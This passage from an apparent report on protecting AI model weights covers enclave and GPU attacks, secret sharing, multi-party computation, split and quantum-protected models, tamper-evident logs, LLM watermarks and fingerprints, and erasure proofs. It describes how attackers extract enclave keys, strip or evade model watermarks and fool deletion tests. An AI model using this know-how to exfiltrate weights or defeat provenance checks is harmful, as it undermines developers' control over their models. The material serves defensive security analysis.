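Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret using software alone. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. Updating the firmware doesn't help a chip whose root secret has leaked, because the secret is fixed in the hardware.

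AMD replied that it saw no need to act, since the attack depended on an earlier flaw that it had already disclosed. This reply is weak because the version system is supposed to contain the damage from old flaws. AMD also cannot call the attack physical and therefore out of scope, since these enclaves are designed to protect against a hostile operator with full control of the machine's software. However, Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and a cautious custodian should have its key service refuse all Milan chips.

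### Weights in GPU memory

Even if the CPU's enclave is secure, the weights may be unencrypted in GPU memory, where they spend most of their time. According to Jain and colleagues, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs restrict access to their memory but do not encrypt it, because decrypting the weights on every use would be too slow. Other authors disagree about Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, a Hopper GPU, does not encrypt its memory but that the newer B100, a Blackwell GPU, does. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights in Blackwell's memory as encrypted.

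Outsiders cannot easily determine whether weights are readable on the H100, because NVIDIA publishes few details about how the chip's protection works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct its workings from patents, partly open software and their own experiments. Until NVIDIA lets someone check, a custodian should assume that the weights are readable.

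Reading the weights from a GPU's memory would be difficult, because the memory is sealed in the same package as the chip, where the device used in TEE.fail would not reach it. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the connections carries a high risk of destroying the chip, though NVIDIA treats sophisticated physical attacks of this kind as out of scope. When eight GPUs share a model, each holds only part of the weights. But a state with thousands of GPUs could accept ruining many of them, since it would need to succeed only once for each part.

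A simpler attack targets the CPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the CPU's enclave holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into that enclave effectively defeats the GPU's protection too.

### What SL5 would require of a chip

The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that do not depend on the CPU in this way. Each chip would have its own identity and key storage, and would control which memory the host computer can read. It would encrypt all traffic to other chips, run only signed code, and resist tampering wherever weights are readable. Developers would test a sample of chips before accepting delivery, partly to confirm that the host can't read the protected memory. The draft also specifies that protection should begin at the factory, because someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can build in a way to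 bypass every other defence.

Thiergart and colleagues find three gaps in current chips:

- Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's enclave.
- The makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop.
- Nothing prevents an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one.

The last of these arises because an AI chip works in many small operations, such as copying or multiplying blocks of numbers. Each may be harmless and properly signed, but a hostile host that chooses their order could use them to move weights into the output. One remedy is firmware that accepts only approved sequences of operations. Another is to run the model as a few large programs that someone has checked as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either would work for all the jobs a developer needs to run, especially training and research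 on a model's internal workings.

They are also unsure whether suitable chips will be available by 2028 or 2029. Designers have to include these features before a chip goes into production, and developing them takes years, so buyers need to ask for them well in advance.

### Possible repairs

Intel has said that it can't fix its memory encryption with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues, so users of existing processors need some other way to decide which machines to trust. Some blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail with location checks, which are meant to confirm that a processor is in a secure data centre. These checks stop someone who buys a server and takes it apart at home, but they don't help if the attacker is the company that runs the data centre, which may well also supply the evidence of location.

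A stricter version is a list of individual processors that the custodian knows to be in safe places. Suppose a key service accepts any of a million processors of a certain type, and that attackers have extracted the keys of one in 100,000. Ten stolen keys would then be in circulation, and any of them would be enough to get the weights. If the service accepts only 1,000 named processors, and theirs are no more likely than others to have leaked, the chance that at least one of them has is

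1 − (1 − 10<sup>−5</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 1%

The improvement is large, but this assumes that listed processors leak at random. An operator who wants the weights would attack a listed processor, and would already have one in the building.

Tamper-responding hardware defends directly against the operator. Sensors around the chip detect an attempt to open or probe it, and the chip erases its keys. Wiesner considered the hardest kind of nuclear safeguard to be a weapon that would destroy itself if someone bypassed the lock. Self-destruction should be easier to accept for AI, because a false alarm would mean losing some hardware and a few hours of service, while the encrypted weights would remain intact in storage. To stop an attack like TEE.fail, though, the sensors would have to protect the CPU and its memory as well as the GPU.

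Chipmakers could also improve memory encryption so that the same data looks different each time the processor writes it. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for a terabyte of memory needs more research. Software can make up for some of the weakness, but probably with a large loss of speed.

*Tessera* (2026) is a research design for the smaller AI chips in devices outside data centres. The weights stay encrypted in main memory, and the chip decrypts them only in its own internal memory, as it needs them. It erases the decrypted data before another program can use that memory. The design is meant to do this at close to full memory speed. If it also worked in large data-centre chips, someone who tapped the main memory would get only encrypted weights.

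As a cheaper measure for existing GPUs, Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the weights in memory so that a thief who copies the raw contents can't easily put them in order. They describe the aim as making theft harder, not keeping the weights secret. The shuffling fails against anyone who controls the software that serves the model, because that software must have access to the order.

### Who is kept out?

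Enclaves work best against a remote thief. An intruder who breaks into a storage system gets encrypted files, and one who takes over the host computer's operating system still can't read the enclave's memory directly. To get readable weights, the thief would need a flaw in the approved software, access to the key service, or an attack on the processor like the one on Milan. But enclaves protect weights only on the machines that use them. At Fireworks, the second group of intruders entered through development machines, where researchers change models constantly and are less likely to work with sealed weights.

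How well an enclave protects weights from a cloud operator depends on whether the threat is an employee or the company. A lone remote administrator faces nearly the same obstacles as an outside thief, as long as the cloud company doesn't also run the key service. A technician who gets a few minutes alone beside a server is a greater danger, though guards and cameras can make it difficult to get that time. If the company itself wants the weights, it controls the guards, cameras and operating systems, and can take as long as it likes. Chuang and colleagues tell enclave users to make sure they trust their cloud company, but many users chose enclaves to avoid having to trust it.

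The owner of the building, or a government that seizes it, is in the strongest position to get the key. With current processors, an owner willing to tamper with the hardware has a realistic chance of getting it, and needs to succeed only once. The custodian may see nothing unusual when an owner gets the key with a forged attestation, whereas soldiers could not have seized an Atomic Energy Commission store unnoticed.

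A custodian can still use enclaves to restrain an operator if the operator doesn't control the building. The operator would manage the software and send the model tasks remotely, while guards who answer to the custodian would keep the operator's staff away from the hardware. An attack like TEE.fail requires both physical access and control of the operating system. The operator couldn't easily get physical access, and the guards wouldn't control the operating system, so the two would have to work together to get the weights that way.

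## Dividing keys or computation among several parties

Sealing the weights in an enclave usually leaves one custodian in charge of the key, who can decrypt the weights alone. Cryptography can prevent any single party from having this power. Splitting the key among several parties is well understood and takes little computation. Splitting the model's computation among them, so that nobody ever has readable weights, would give a stronger veto, but it is still far too slow for large models.

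### Splitting a secret

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a threshold scheme, a way to split a secret among *n* parties so that any *k* of them can recover it but fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

Suppose three parties want to share the secret number 7 so that any two can recover it. They calculate modulo 11, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 12 becomes 1. A dealer chooses a random slope, here 5, and draws the line

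*y* = 7 + 5*x* (mod 11)

The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0. The dealer gives each party the height at a different point as its share. At *x* = 1 the height is 12, which becomes 1. At *x* = 2 it is 17, which becomes 6, and at *x* = 3 it is 22, which becomes 0.

Any two parties can work back to the secret:

- Shares 1 and 6: the line rises by 5 in one step, so at *x* = 0 it is at 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.
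- Shares 6 and 0: the line changes by −6, which is 5 modulo 11. Two steps back from 6 is 6 − 10 = −4, again 7.
- Shares 1 and 0: the line changes by −1, or 10, over two steps, which is 5 per step. One step back from 1 is −4, again 7.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The party with the 6 knows that the line passes through 6 at *x* = 2, but a secret of 0 with a slope of 3 fits that, as does a secret of 1 with a slope of 8. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all of them remain equally likely, however much computing power the party has.

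To require *k* shares, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes *k* points to fix:

*y* = *s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + … + *a*<sub>*k*−1</sub>*x*<sup>*k*−1</sup> (mod *p*)

Here *s* is the secret, the *a*'s are random, and *p* is a prime larger than any possible secret. For a 256-bit encryption key, each share is about as long as the key.

The choice of *k* determines who has a veto. In a two-of-three scheme, no single party has one, because the other two can go ahead without it. The table uses the earlier 2% yearly chance that a party becomes willing to misuse the weights and a 2% chance that it loses its share, with all of these events independent.

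| Shares needed | Can one party block the others? | Misuse within a year | Everyone locked out within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | No | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 2 of 3 | No | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | Yes | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

If every party has a veto, one lost card or one bankrupt shareholder can block access to a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A developer might well guard against that risk by keeping a spare readable copy, which the scheme would not cover.

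### When the key comes together

Suppose a developer encrypts a model's weights, splits the key among three parties and destroys every other copy. To start the model, two parties send in their shares, a machine assembles the key, and the weights are decrypted into memory. Anyone who can read that memory can then copy the terabyte of unencrypted weights without anybody's consent. If one of the two parties changes its mind the next day, it can't use its share to prevent copying, because the shares only control decryption.

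Some schemes let the parties decrypt the weights together without assembling the key. This protects the key, but the decrypted weights are still readable. The parties can also require that decryption happen only inside an enclave, and they then keep their veto for as long as the enclave keeps the weights secret.

### The internet's root key

A threshold scheme has protected the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS) since 2010. DNS turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures starts from the root key, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for that key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the root key signs only other keys, and a separate company, Verisign, uses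 those keys to sign everything else.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the rules for the ceremonies, which IANA runs as part of ICANN. The private key stays inside tamper-resistant devices in guarded facilities. It may leave a device only when encrypted, for backup or transfer to another facility. Three of seven officers must insert their credentials to activate a device, and enough of them must stay while it is on. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. A separate group of seven holds shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and recovery requires five of them. Each member must prove once a year that they still have their share.

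IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists a meeting about every three months, at which officers normally sign the working keys for one quarter. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, they signed nine months' worth and did not meet again until the following February. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* invites the public to watch a live broadcast and to read the draft script beforehand.

The ceremony makes secret use very hard, but it would not stop soldiers. All the equipment needed to activate the devices stays in the facility, the officers are assigned keys to safe deposit boxes, and the policy sets every smartcard's PIN to 11223344. However, an intruder who drilled open the boxes would leave obvious damage, and the policy calls "undetected theft, tampering, or unauthorized use" completely unacceptable. The few AEC staff among 500 military personnel gave the same kind of protection against secret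 use.

A key like this is much easier to guard than a model. It has 2,048 bits, and the example model has about four billion times as many, so the key fits in one small device that does all the signing itself. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the signatures the device produces. The device does one narrow job, and observers can check each step against a script. A model runs on thousands of chips and answers requests at all hours, and nobody can list those requests in advance. Three officers could not review a million conversations, and even if they did, they often could not tell which ones were harmful.

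ICANN can also replace the root key. A new one took over on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, the change went as planned, although ICANN was investigating reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027, after which a stolen copy should be useless on any computer that has updated its trusted keys. Nobody can revoke model weights, because a thief can run the model without anyone else having to trust it.

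The ceremony could still suit decisions about weights that a developer might make only a few times a year, such as sending the decryption key to a new data centre or opening a sealed backup. Observers could check each one against a script.

### Computing without anyone holding the model

Giving each party a veto over every use would require running the model without ever combining its weights. Martic, Leike and colleagues asked in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) whether several parties could share a model so that each had to consent to every calculation, in both training and use. Secure multi-party computation does this by calculating directly on each party's share of the model.

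The earlier example shows how. Let the secret 7 be one of the model's weights, with shares 1, 6 and 0, and let the input be 4. Each party multiplies its share by 4, which gives 4, 24 (which is 2 modulo 11) and 0. The line through the first two results falls by 2 at each step, so its value at *x* = 0 is 6. This is correct because 7 × 4 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. The parties have multiplied the input by a weight that none of them knows. Real systems use a much larger modulus so that the results do not wrap around.

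If too few parties take part, the model stops producing output, and the remaining parties can learn nothing from their shares. A party with a veto could therefore stop the model in the middle of a sentence.

Dividing a model's computation among several parties makes it slow. Each party can multiply its share of a secret weight by a known input without communicating, but after the first layer the inputs are secret too, and multiplying two secret numbers requires the parties to exchange messages. Steps that are simple on an ordinary chip, such as turning scores into probabilities, take several rounds of messages each. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates on encrypted numbers, avoids most of the messages but needs far more computation.

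*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 such systems for language models and similar designs. The size of the largest model run under conventional protection rose from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, then stopped rising. A 70-billion-parameter model has also been run, but with only part of the calculation encrypted. The paper also fits curves for resource use to the published measurements and projects them to larger models.

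| Method | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, with one-time keys from a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three servers holding shares | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, shares plus homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, 32 requests at once | 52 seconds | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
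| Homomorphic encryption, one request | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so these methods are between 1,000 and 100,000 times slower. If the fastest one keeps scaling the same way up to the example model's trillion parameters, it would take about 12 minutes per token and about two and a half days for a 300-token reply. That model is far larger than any tested, but an error of a factor of two in the estimate would hardly matter.

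The fastest method also needs a stock of secret numbers prepared in advance. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues estimate this stock at about 1.4 terabytes, which would take about 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network. The two minutes in the table do not include this. On BERT-large, a small language model from 2018, *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the prepared material for one 128-token input from 49 to 37 gigabytes and the running time from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds. These reductions of about a quarter are useful, but a large model needs a several-thousandfold reduction.

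Adding parties should strengthen the check, but it slows the computation further. In tests reported in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, even with no network between the parties.

Joint computation is also hard to combine with a cap on outgoing data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the parties would exchange between 18 and 58 gigabytes for each token. Under the illustrative cap of 100 kilobytes a second, one token would take between two days and a week. The parties could drop the cap, since the data leaving each building would be useless alone, but a thief who broke into enough of the buildings could then copy the shares out quickly.

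Most of the published systems also assume better behaviour from the parties than a check on power can rely on. Of the 62 systems, 55 are designed for parties that may try to learn secrets but always follow the agreed procedure, and only four are meant to withstand parties that break it. The fastest method also requires trusting its dealer, which could recover everything by working with either server. Many of the systems were built for a company that hides its model from customers but keeps readable weights itself. Das and colleagues note that multiplying by the weights takes more work when the weights are also split, so running a model under real divided custody could be slower than some of these figures suggest.

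*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) compares enclaves, which slow a model by only a few percent, with joint computation, which takes about five minutes per token on a model of 7 billion parameters. Few companies would choose joint computation, despite the known attacks on enclaves. It might be tolerable for a very dangerous model that a committee consults rarely and only for one-word answers.

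### The origin problem

Splitting a key or a model among several parties does not remove copies that someone already has. The device that holds the internet's root key also generated it, in front of witnesses, so no person has ever had the key in readable form. But a model's developer normally has readable copies throughout training, such as the 90 daily checkpoints in the earlier count. If the developer splits the key among three honest institutions but keeps an old drive with one of those copies, the institutions can block everyone's use of the model except the developer's.

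The complete solution is to train the model in divided form from the beginning. Martic and colleagues ruled out doing this with cryptography because they estimated that multi-party methods would multiply the computation by more than 24 and homomorphic encryption by more than 1,000. If costs rose in proportion, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would become at least $1.9 billion with multi-party methods or $78 billion with homomorphic encryption, excluding communication costs.

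Martic and colleagues proposed a division that takes less computation, in which each party holds some of the model's layers in readable form. One party runs the first layer and sends the result to another, which runs the rest. Neither has the whole model, and running it this way takes little more computation than usual. However, a party can try to retrain the layers it lacks. Martic and colleagues measured how much computation this takes as a fraction of the original training. In their tests on image classifiers and game-playing programs, the number of missing parameters mattered much less than where in the model they were. Among the image classifiers, the one with shortcut connections that let information skip layers was easier to complete. Today's language models have such connections, which suggests they may also be easier to complete, but these experiments are too old and too different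 to settle the matter. The experiments also give only an upper limit on the computation needed, since a thief may find a faster way to retrain.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called for working demonstrations of shared control, whether by splitting models, by joint computation or with enclaves. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, have since produced something close to one for split models. Their method is designed for many strangers training a model together over the internet. Any of them might leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every part. The defence is to keep changing the parts so that old and new ones do not fit together. Suppose one party multiplies by 2 and the next by 3, for a total of 6. If the first multiplies its number by 5 to get 10, and the second divides its number by 5 to get 0.6, the total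 is still 6. A thief who combines the old 2 with the new 0.6 gets 1.2. The real system uses random matrices in place of the 5, and the parties discard them after use.

A model of about a billion parameters ran roughly 3% slower with a change every 30 seconds, and training took 1.6% longer in separate tests on small models. When the researchers combined mismatched parts and tried to repair them by retraining, they needed at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. That is a strong deterrent, but it falls short of the standard in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which requires that extracting a usable model cost more than training a new one.

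Long and colleagues simulated their method on single machines. It assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker has only a small fraction of the computers. If three institutions shared a model instead, each would hold about a third of it in readable form. Two that conspired would have to retrain only the last third, and all three could put the whole model together in an afternoon. Thousands of participants would find it much harder to conspire, but also much harder to veto a use of the model. Long and colleagues warn that their method could let people run harmful services that nobody can inspect or take down.

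### Programs that nobody can copy

Every method so far tries to keep people from reaching something they could copy. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether quantum physics could make the program itself uncopyable. Without quantum mechanics, copy-protection is trivially impossible, according to *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020). But under the no-cloning theorem, no device can duplicate an unknown quantum state.

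Quantum copy-protection would turn a program into a quantum state that its holder can run but not duplicate. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) describes a strong version, in which someone who has *n* copies of a protected program cannot equip *n* + 1 people to run it. Giving away a copy would therefore mean losing the use of it, and an inspector could count the copies.

Aaronson showed that quantum copy-protection is possible for any program that nobody can learn from its outputs, but only with an oracle, an imaginary black box that everyone can query and nobody can open. Nobody knows how to build such a box. Learnable programs cannot be protected, because a user can reconstruct them from their outputs without copying them. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes a result by Ananth and La Placa, who proved, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that some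 unlearnable programs cannot be protected either. Their examples are contrived, but they mean that no method can protect every unlearnable program.

Later constructions copy-protect narrow classes of programs, such as those that report only whether a computed result matches a hidden target, as a password checker does. *How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Coladangelo and Gunn, 2023) presents a technique that would protect any program as well as any method can, and proves that it actually prevents copying for a much larger class. But the technique depends on a way of scrambling programs that the paper constructs only with an oracle. No one knows whether a language model belongs to any class that can be protected. It may well not, because training on a model's answers already recovers part of what it can do.

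Two related ideas come close to what a custodian would want. Ananth and La Placa's software leasing lets an owner lend a program and detect whether the borrower kept a working copy, which is the assurance the AEC had when a squadron returned a core. A one-time program would run only once, so a custodian could allow a single use. *Uncloneable Cryptography* reports that one-time programs are impossible without special hardware, but that Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila built quantum ones by assuming a simple memory device that can be read only once.

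In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam proposed certified deletion, which lets a recipient of encrypted data prove that they have deleted it. Ordinary encrypted files do not allow this. The sender encodes a message in quantum particles, and a recipient who does not yet have the key can measure the particles in a way that destroys the message and produces a certificate. A recipient who sends back a valid certificate cannot read the message even if the key leaks later.

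None of this helps with the weights of today's models, which are ordinary bits from the first step of training. Encoding them in a quantum state would leave every existing file as copyable as before. It would also take something like 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> quantum bits for the example model and a quantum computer able to run it, far beyond any machine that exists. Protecting a short decryption key this way is more realistic, but the weights it unlocks would still be ordinary bits.

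## Audit logs, tracing leaks and proving deletion

No safeguard described so far rules out a copy of the weights, so a custodian also needs evidence of what has happened to them. A log can record who used the weights, a hidden mark can identify the source of a leaked copy, and a deletion test can confirm that a machine no longer holds them. It is much harder to show that no other copy exists.

### Tamper-evident logs

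An administrator can edit an ordinary log without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log ties each entry to the ones before it with a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that attestation uses. Alongside each entry *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, the log stores

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = Hash(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Suppose entry 40 records that an engineer copied a checkpoint to a laptop, and somebody later changes "laptop" to "server". That changes the 40th hash, which changes the 41st, and so on to the end. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash last week can recompute the chain and find that the result no longer matches.

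Without the auditor's note, the forger could recompute every later hash and present a consistent false log. Someone outside the forger's control must therefore have kept a recent hash. Starting in 1995, the company Surety printed a hash every week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, so a forger would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

A long chain is slow to check, so many systems arrange the hashes in a tree. They hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one hash is left at the top. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a billion, the log's keeper needs to show only about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

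Both methods prove that nobody has altered the recorded events, but not that the log is complete. If the engineer copies the checkpoint with a tool that writes no log entry, every hash will still be correct.

Web security has a partial answer to this. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. In 2011, intruders used its systems to make at least 531 false certificates. Investigators could not rule out more, because the intruders had tampered with the company's logs. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject most new certificates unless the operators of public logs have promised to list them. An intruder can still make an unlisted certificate, but it is of little use because these browsers won't accept it.

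A custodian can get the same effect for sealed weights by having the key service write a log entry before it releases a decryption key. The log of releases is complete if there is no other way to get the key. But once the weights are readable, they can be copied without anyone's acceptance, so there is no comparable point at which to require a log entry.

The chips do not keep a reliable record either. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. An operator can therefore falsify the record at its source, and the hashes will then preserve the false version. Hiding activity is even easier for insiders who can switch logging off.

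A log is still useful against an intruder with less control than that. Investigations such as the one at Fireworks AI depend on records the intruders could not edit.

### Ledgers and double spending

Digital money is also made of copyable bits, yet nobody can spend the same bitcoin twice. An owner spends a coin by signing a message that transfers it to someone else, and could easily sign a second message sending the same coin to another person. Since 2009, Bitcoin has used a public ledger to block the second transfer. Thousands of computers keep the same list of transfers and reject any transfer of a coin that its owner has already spent. Rewriting the list would take an enormous amount of computation.

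The ledger makes ownership of a coin scarce, which is enough for money because a coin is worth only what other people will give for it, and they check the ledger first. But the ledger doesn't stop people from copying content. In March 2021 Christie's sold the ledger entry for a digital collage by the artist Beeple for $69 million, and anyone can still download the picture.

A ledger of model licences could establish who was entitled to run a model and who had transferred that right to whom. But it would not stop a thief from running stolen weights unless the chips required a ledger entry to run them, and the thief could look for chips without that restriction.

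### A different mark in every copy

A custodian who has to give the weights to several organisations can hide a different mark in each copy. If a copy leaks, the mark shows which organisation received it. Film studios do this with the preview copies they send to awards voters. In 2004 they traced pirated films to copies marked for the actor Carmine Caridi. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences expelled him, but the films stayed on the internet.

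In a message quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch called Mistral's leaked model "quantised (and watermarked)". He knew that it came from a customer's employee, but did not say whether he had learned this from the watermark.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to mark thousands of copies of a model without retraining it for each one. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Each licensee gets a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The owner trains 64 small adjustments to the weights, one for each value in each position, and makes a licensee's copy by adding the 16 that correspond to its code.

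Each position in the code also has a secret trigger phrase. When the owner puts that phrase in front of a prompt, the router selects an expert that stands for the licensee's symbol at that position. The owner can read the whole code with sixteen phrases. The owner can also compare the leaked weights with the unmarked original and work out which adjustments they contain.

In tests on five models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, the owner identified every copy from its weights, even among 10,000 licensees. When the owner could only send questions and read the answers, 128 questions per copy recovered the full code in 234 of 240 cases. The marked models kept an average of 96.9% of their accuracy on four kinds of task, but one model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, a drop that a paying licensee would notice.

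Licensees could also try to blur the marks by combining their copies. If three licensees average their weights, a symbol that two share appears at two-thirds strength and the third licensee's symbol at one-third, so the owner can often work out who took part. With 100 licensees, Liu and colleagues identified every member of groups of up to 20 in every trial. With 10,000 licensees the limit fell to five, though a longer list of adjustments raised it to 20. A developer that shares its best model with three cloud companies and five partners would be well within these limits. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same threat by adding noise to each user's copy to hide where the mark is.

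### Do the marks survive?

A thief usually changes stolen weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the changes that researchers usually test a mark against: further training, rounding the weights to fewer bits, removing some of them, and merging the model with another.

Rounding the weights damages the mark least. Liu and colleagues could still read their marks in weights rounded to three bits each, by which point some of the models were useless. Removing a quarter of the experts in the marked layers barely affected the models, but the trigger phrases then recovered only 69% to 77% of the symbols, while comparison with the original weights still recovered all of them. The mark is therefore more reliable when the owner can obtain the leaked file than when the thief offers the model only as an online service.

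Further training is a greater threat. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested a different kind of mark, which makes a model favour certain words so that its owner can recognise its text. The mark is the same in every copy, so it identifies the model but not the leaker. After the weights were rounded to eight bits or 30% of them were removed, the test still detected the mark in 86% to 95% of short passages. After 500 steps of further training, it detected the mark in 29% of passages from one model and 12% from another.

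Even a 12% detection rate is useful to an owner who can collect many passages. At that rate, about 58 of 500 passages would test positive, whereas none of 500 from the unmarked model did. But a thief can train the model for longer. *OpenStamp* (2026), which introduced this kind of mark, tracked four designs through 2,500 training steps, or about 60 million tokens, and all four kept getting weaker.

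Liu and colleagues report that at least 98% of their symbols survived further training, but that training lasted only 300 steps, with two examples in each. They also assume that a thief can't afford to train an equivalent model or copy one on a large scale from its outputs. That assumption is reasonable for a company that breaks its licence to save money, but not for a state.

Results on merging vary widely. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) warns that users can accidentally remove a text mark when they merge models for ordinary reasons, and presents the first text mark designed to survive merging. In *KinGuard* (2026), merging quickly erased two older marks, while the paper's new mark stayed close to 100% detectable. In *FPEdit* (2025), the paper's mark faded as the unmarked model's share of the merge grew. Merging is probably a smaller danger for a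 secret frontier model, because it normally needs a second model with the same layout and a common origin, which a thief may not have.

Many of these marks are secret questions that only the marked model answers in a particular odd way. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 of them into one model of 8 billion parameters with little loss of ability. An owner needs many questions, partly to give each recipient a different set and partly because asking a question may reveal it. In their design, an unmarked model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving any one of the answers, so its chance of getting 20 out of 20 right is at most about 1 in 3.5 billion. However, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) later found that a determined host could almost always defeat the remote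 check for nine of ten recent schemes, including this one.

A thief who tries to remove a mark cannot easily tell whether it worked. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of leaks among organisations that train a model together, argues that this uncertainty preserves the deterrent, because colluders cannot reliably estimate their chance of being caught. It also notes that a participant might steal an earlier, less well marked version. Similarly, someone stealing from a single developer could take a late checkpoint saved before the developer added marks.

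Deterrence works on people who have something to lose. A cloud company that leaked a model could be sued and lose its customers, but a government that had seized the weights would not worry much about either. The owner also has to find a suspect model before testing it, and a thief who runs the model privately gives the owner nothing to test.

Even a perfectly readable mark shows only whose copy leaked. If an intruder stole the copy from an honest partner, the mark would identify that partner. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the developer also holds all 64 adjustments, so it could leak a copy marked with any partner's code. A court would have to trust the developer unless an independent party issued the codes and kept the adjustments.

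### Proofs of erasure

A custodian who ends an arrangement may need to know that the other party has deleted its copy. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik showed how a device can prove this without trusted hardware. They designed the method for small sensors that might contain malicious software.

1. The verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
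2. The device stores them, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The device sends them all back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random bits can't be compressed, so a device that returns enough of them to fill its memory had no room for anything else. To save traffic, the device can instead return a short checksum, calculated using the last bits to arrive as the key. It can't start calculating until it has the key, so it must first store all the other bits. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random bits took about a minute and the fastest checksum took 28 seconds.

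The same idea would be practical for an AI server. If the server had 30 terabytes of memory and disk space, a connection of 10 gigabits a second would fill it in under seven hours. The verifier could then ask for randomly chosen blocks. If the server had secretly kept the one-terabyte example model, it would be missing a thirtieth of the random data, and the chance that at least one of 204 requests exposed this would be

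1 − (29/30)<sup>204</sup> ≈ 99.9%

Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help. An operator of AI servers could violate all three assumptions. For example, solid-state drives contain spare storage beyond their advertised capacity, often 7% or more. Drives totaling 30 terabytes would have over two terabytes of spare storage, enough for two copies of the example model if the operator can alter the drives' internal software. To rule this out, inspectors would have to open the machines or destroy the drives.

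A device can also defeat these tests trivially if another machine answers for it, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. They allow the device to communicate during the test but require each answer so quickly that a distant machine could not supply it. In a data centre, the other machine could be in the next rack. A signal takes about a tenth of a microsecond to travel ten metres along a fibre and back, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in a server's response time. It would be easier to unplug the network cables during the test.

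Nobody seems to have tried these protocols at anything like this scale. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025), the first practical comparison, tested seven protocols on three small devices with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven were feasible, though they took several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting.

A successful test proves only that the tested machine holds no copy of the weights. The operator may have copied them to a portable drive beforehand, and an inspector can't test a device they don't know about.

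### South Africa's uranium

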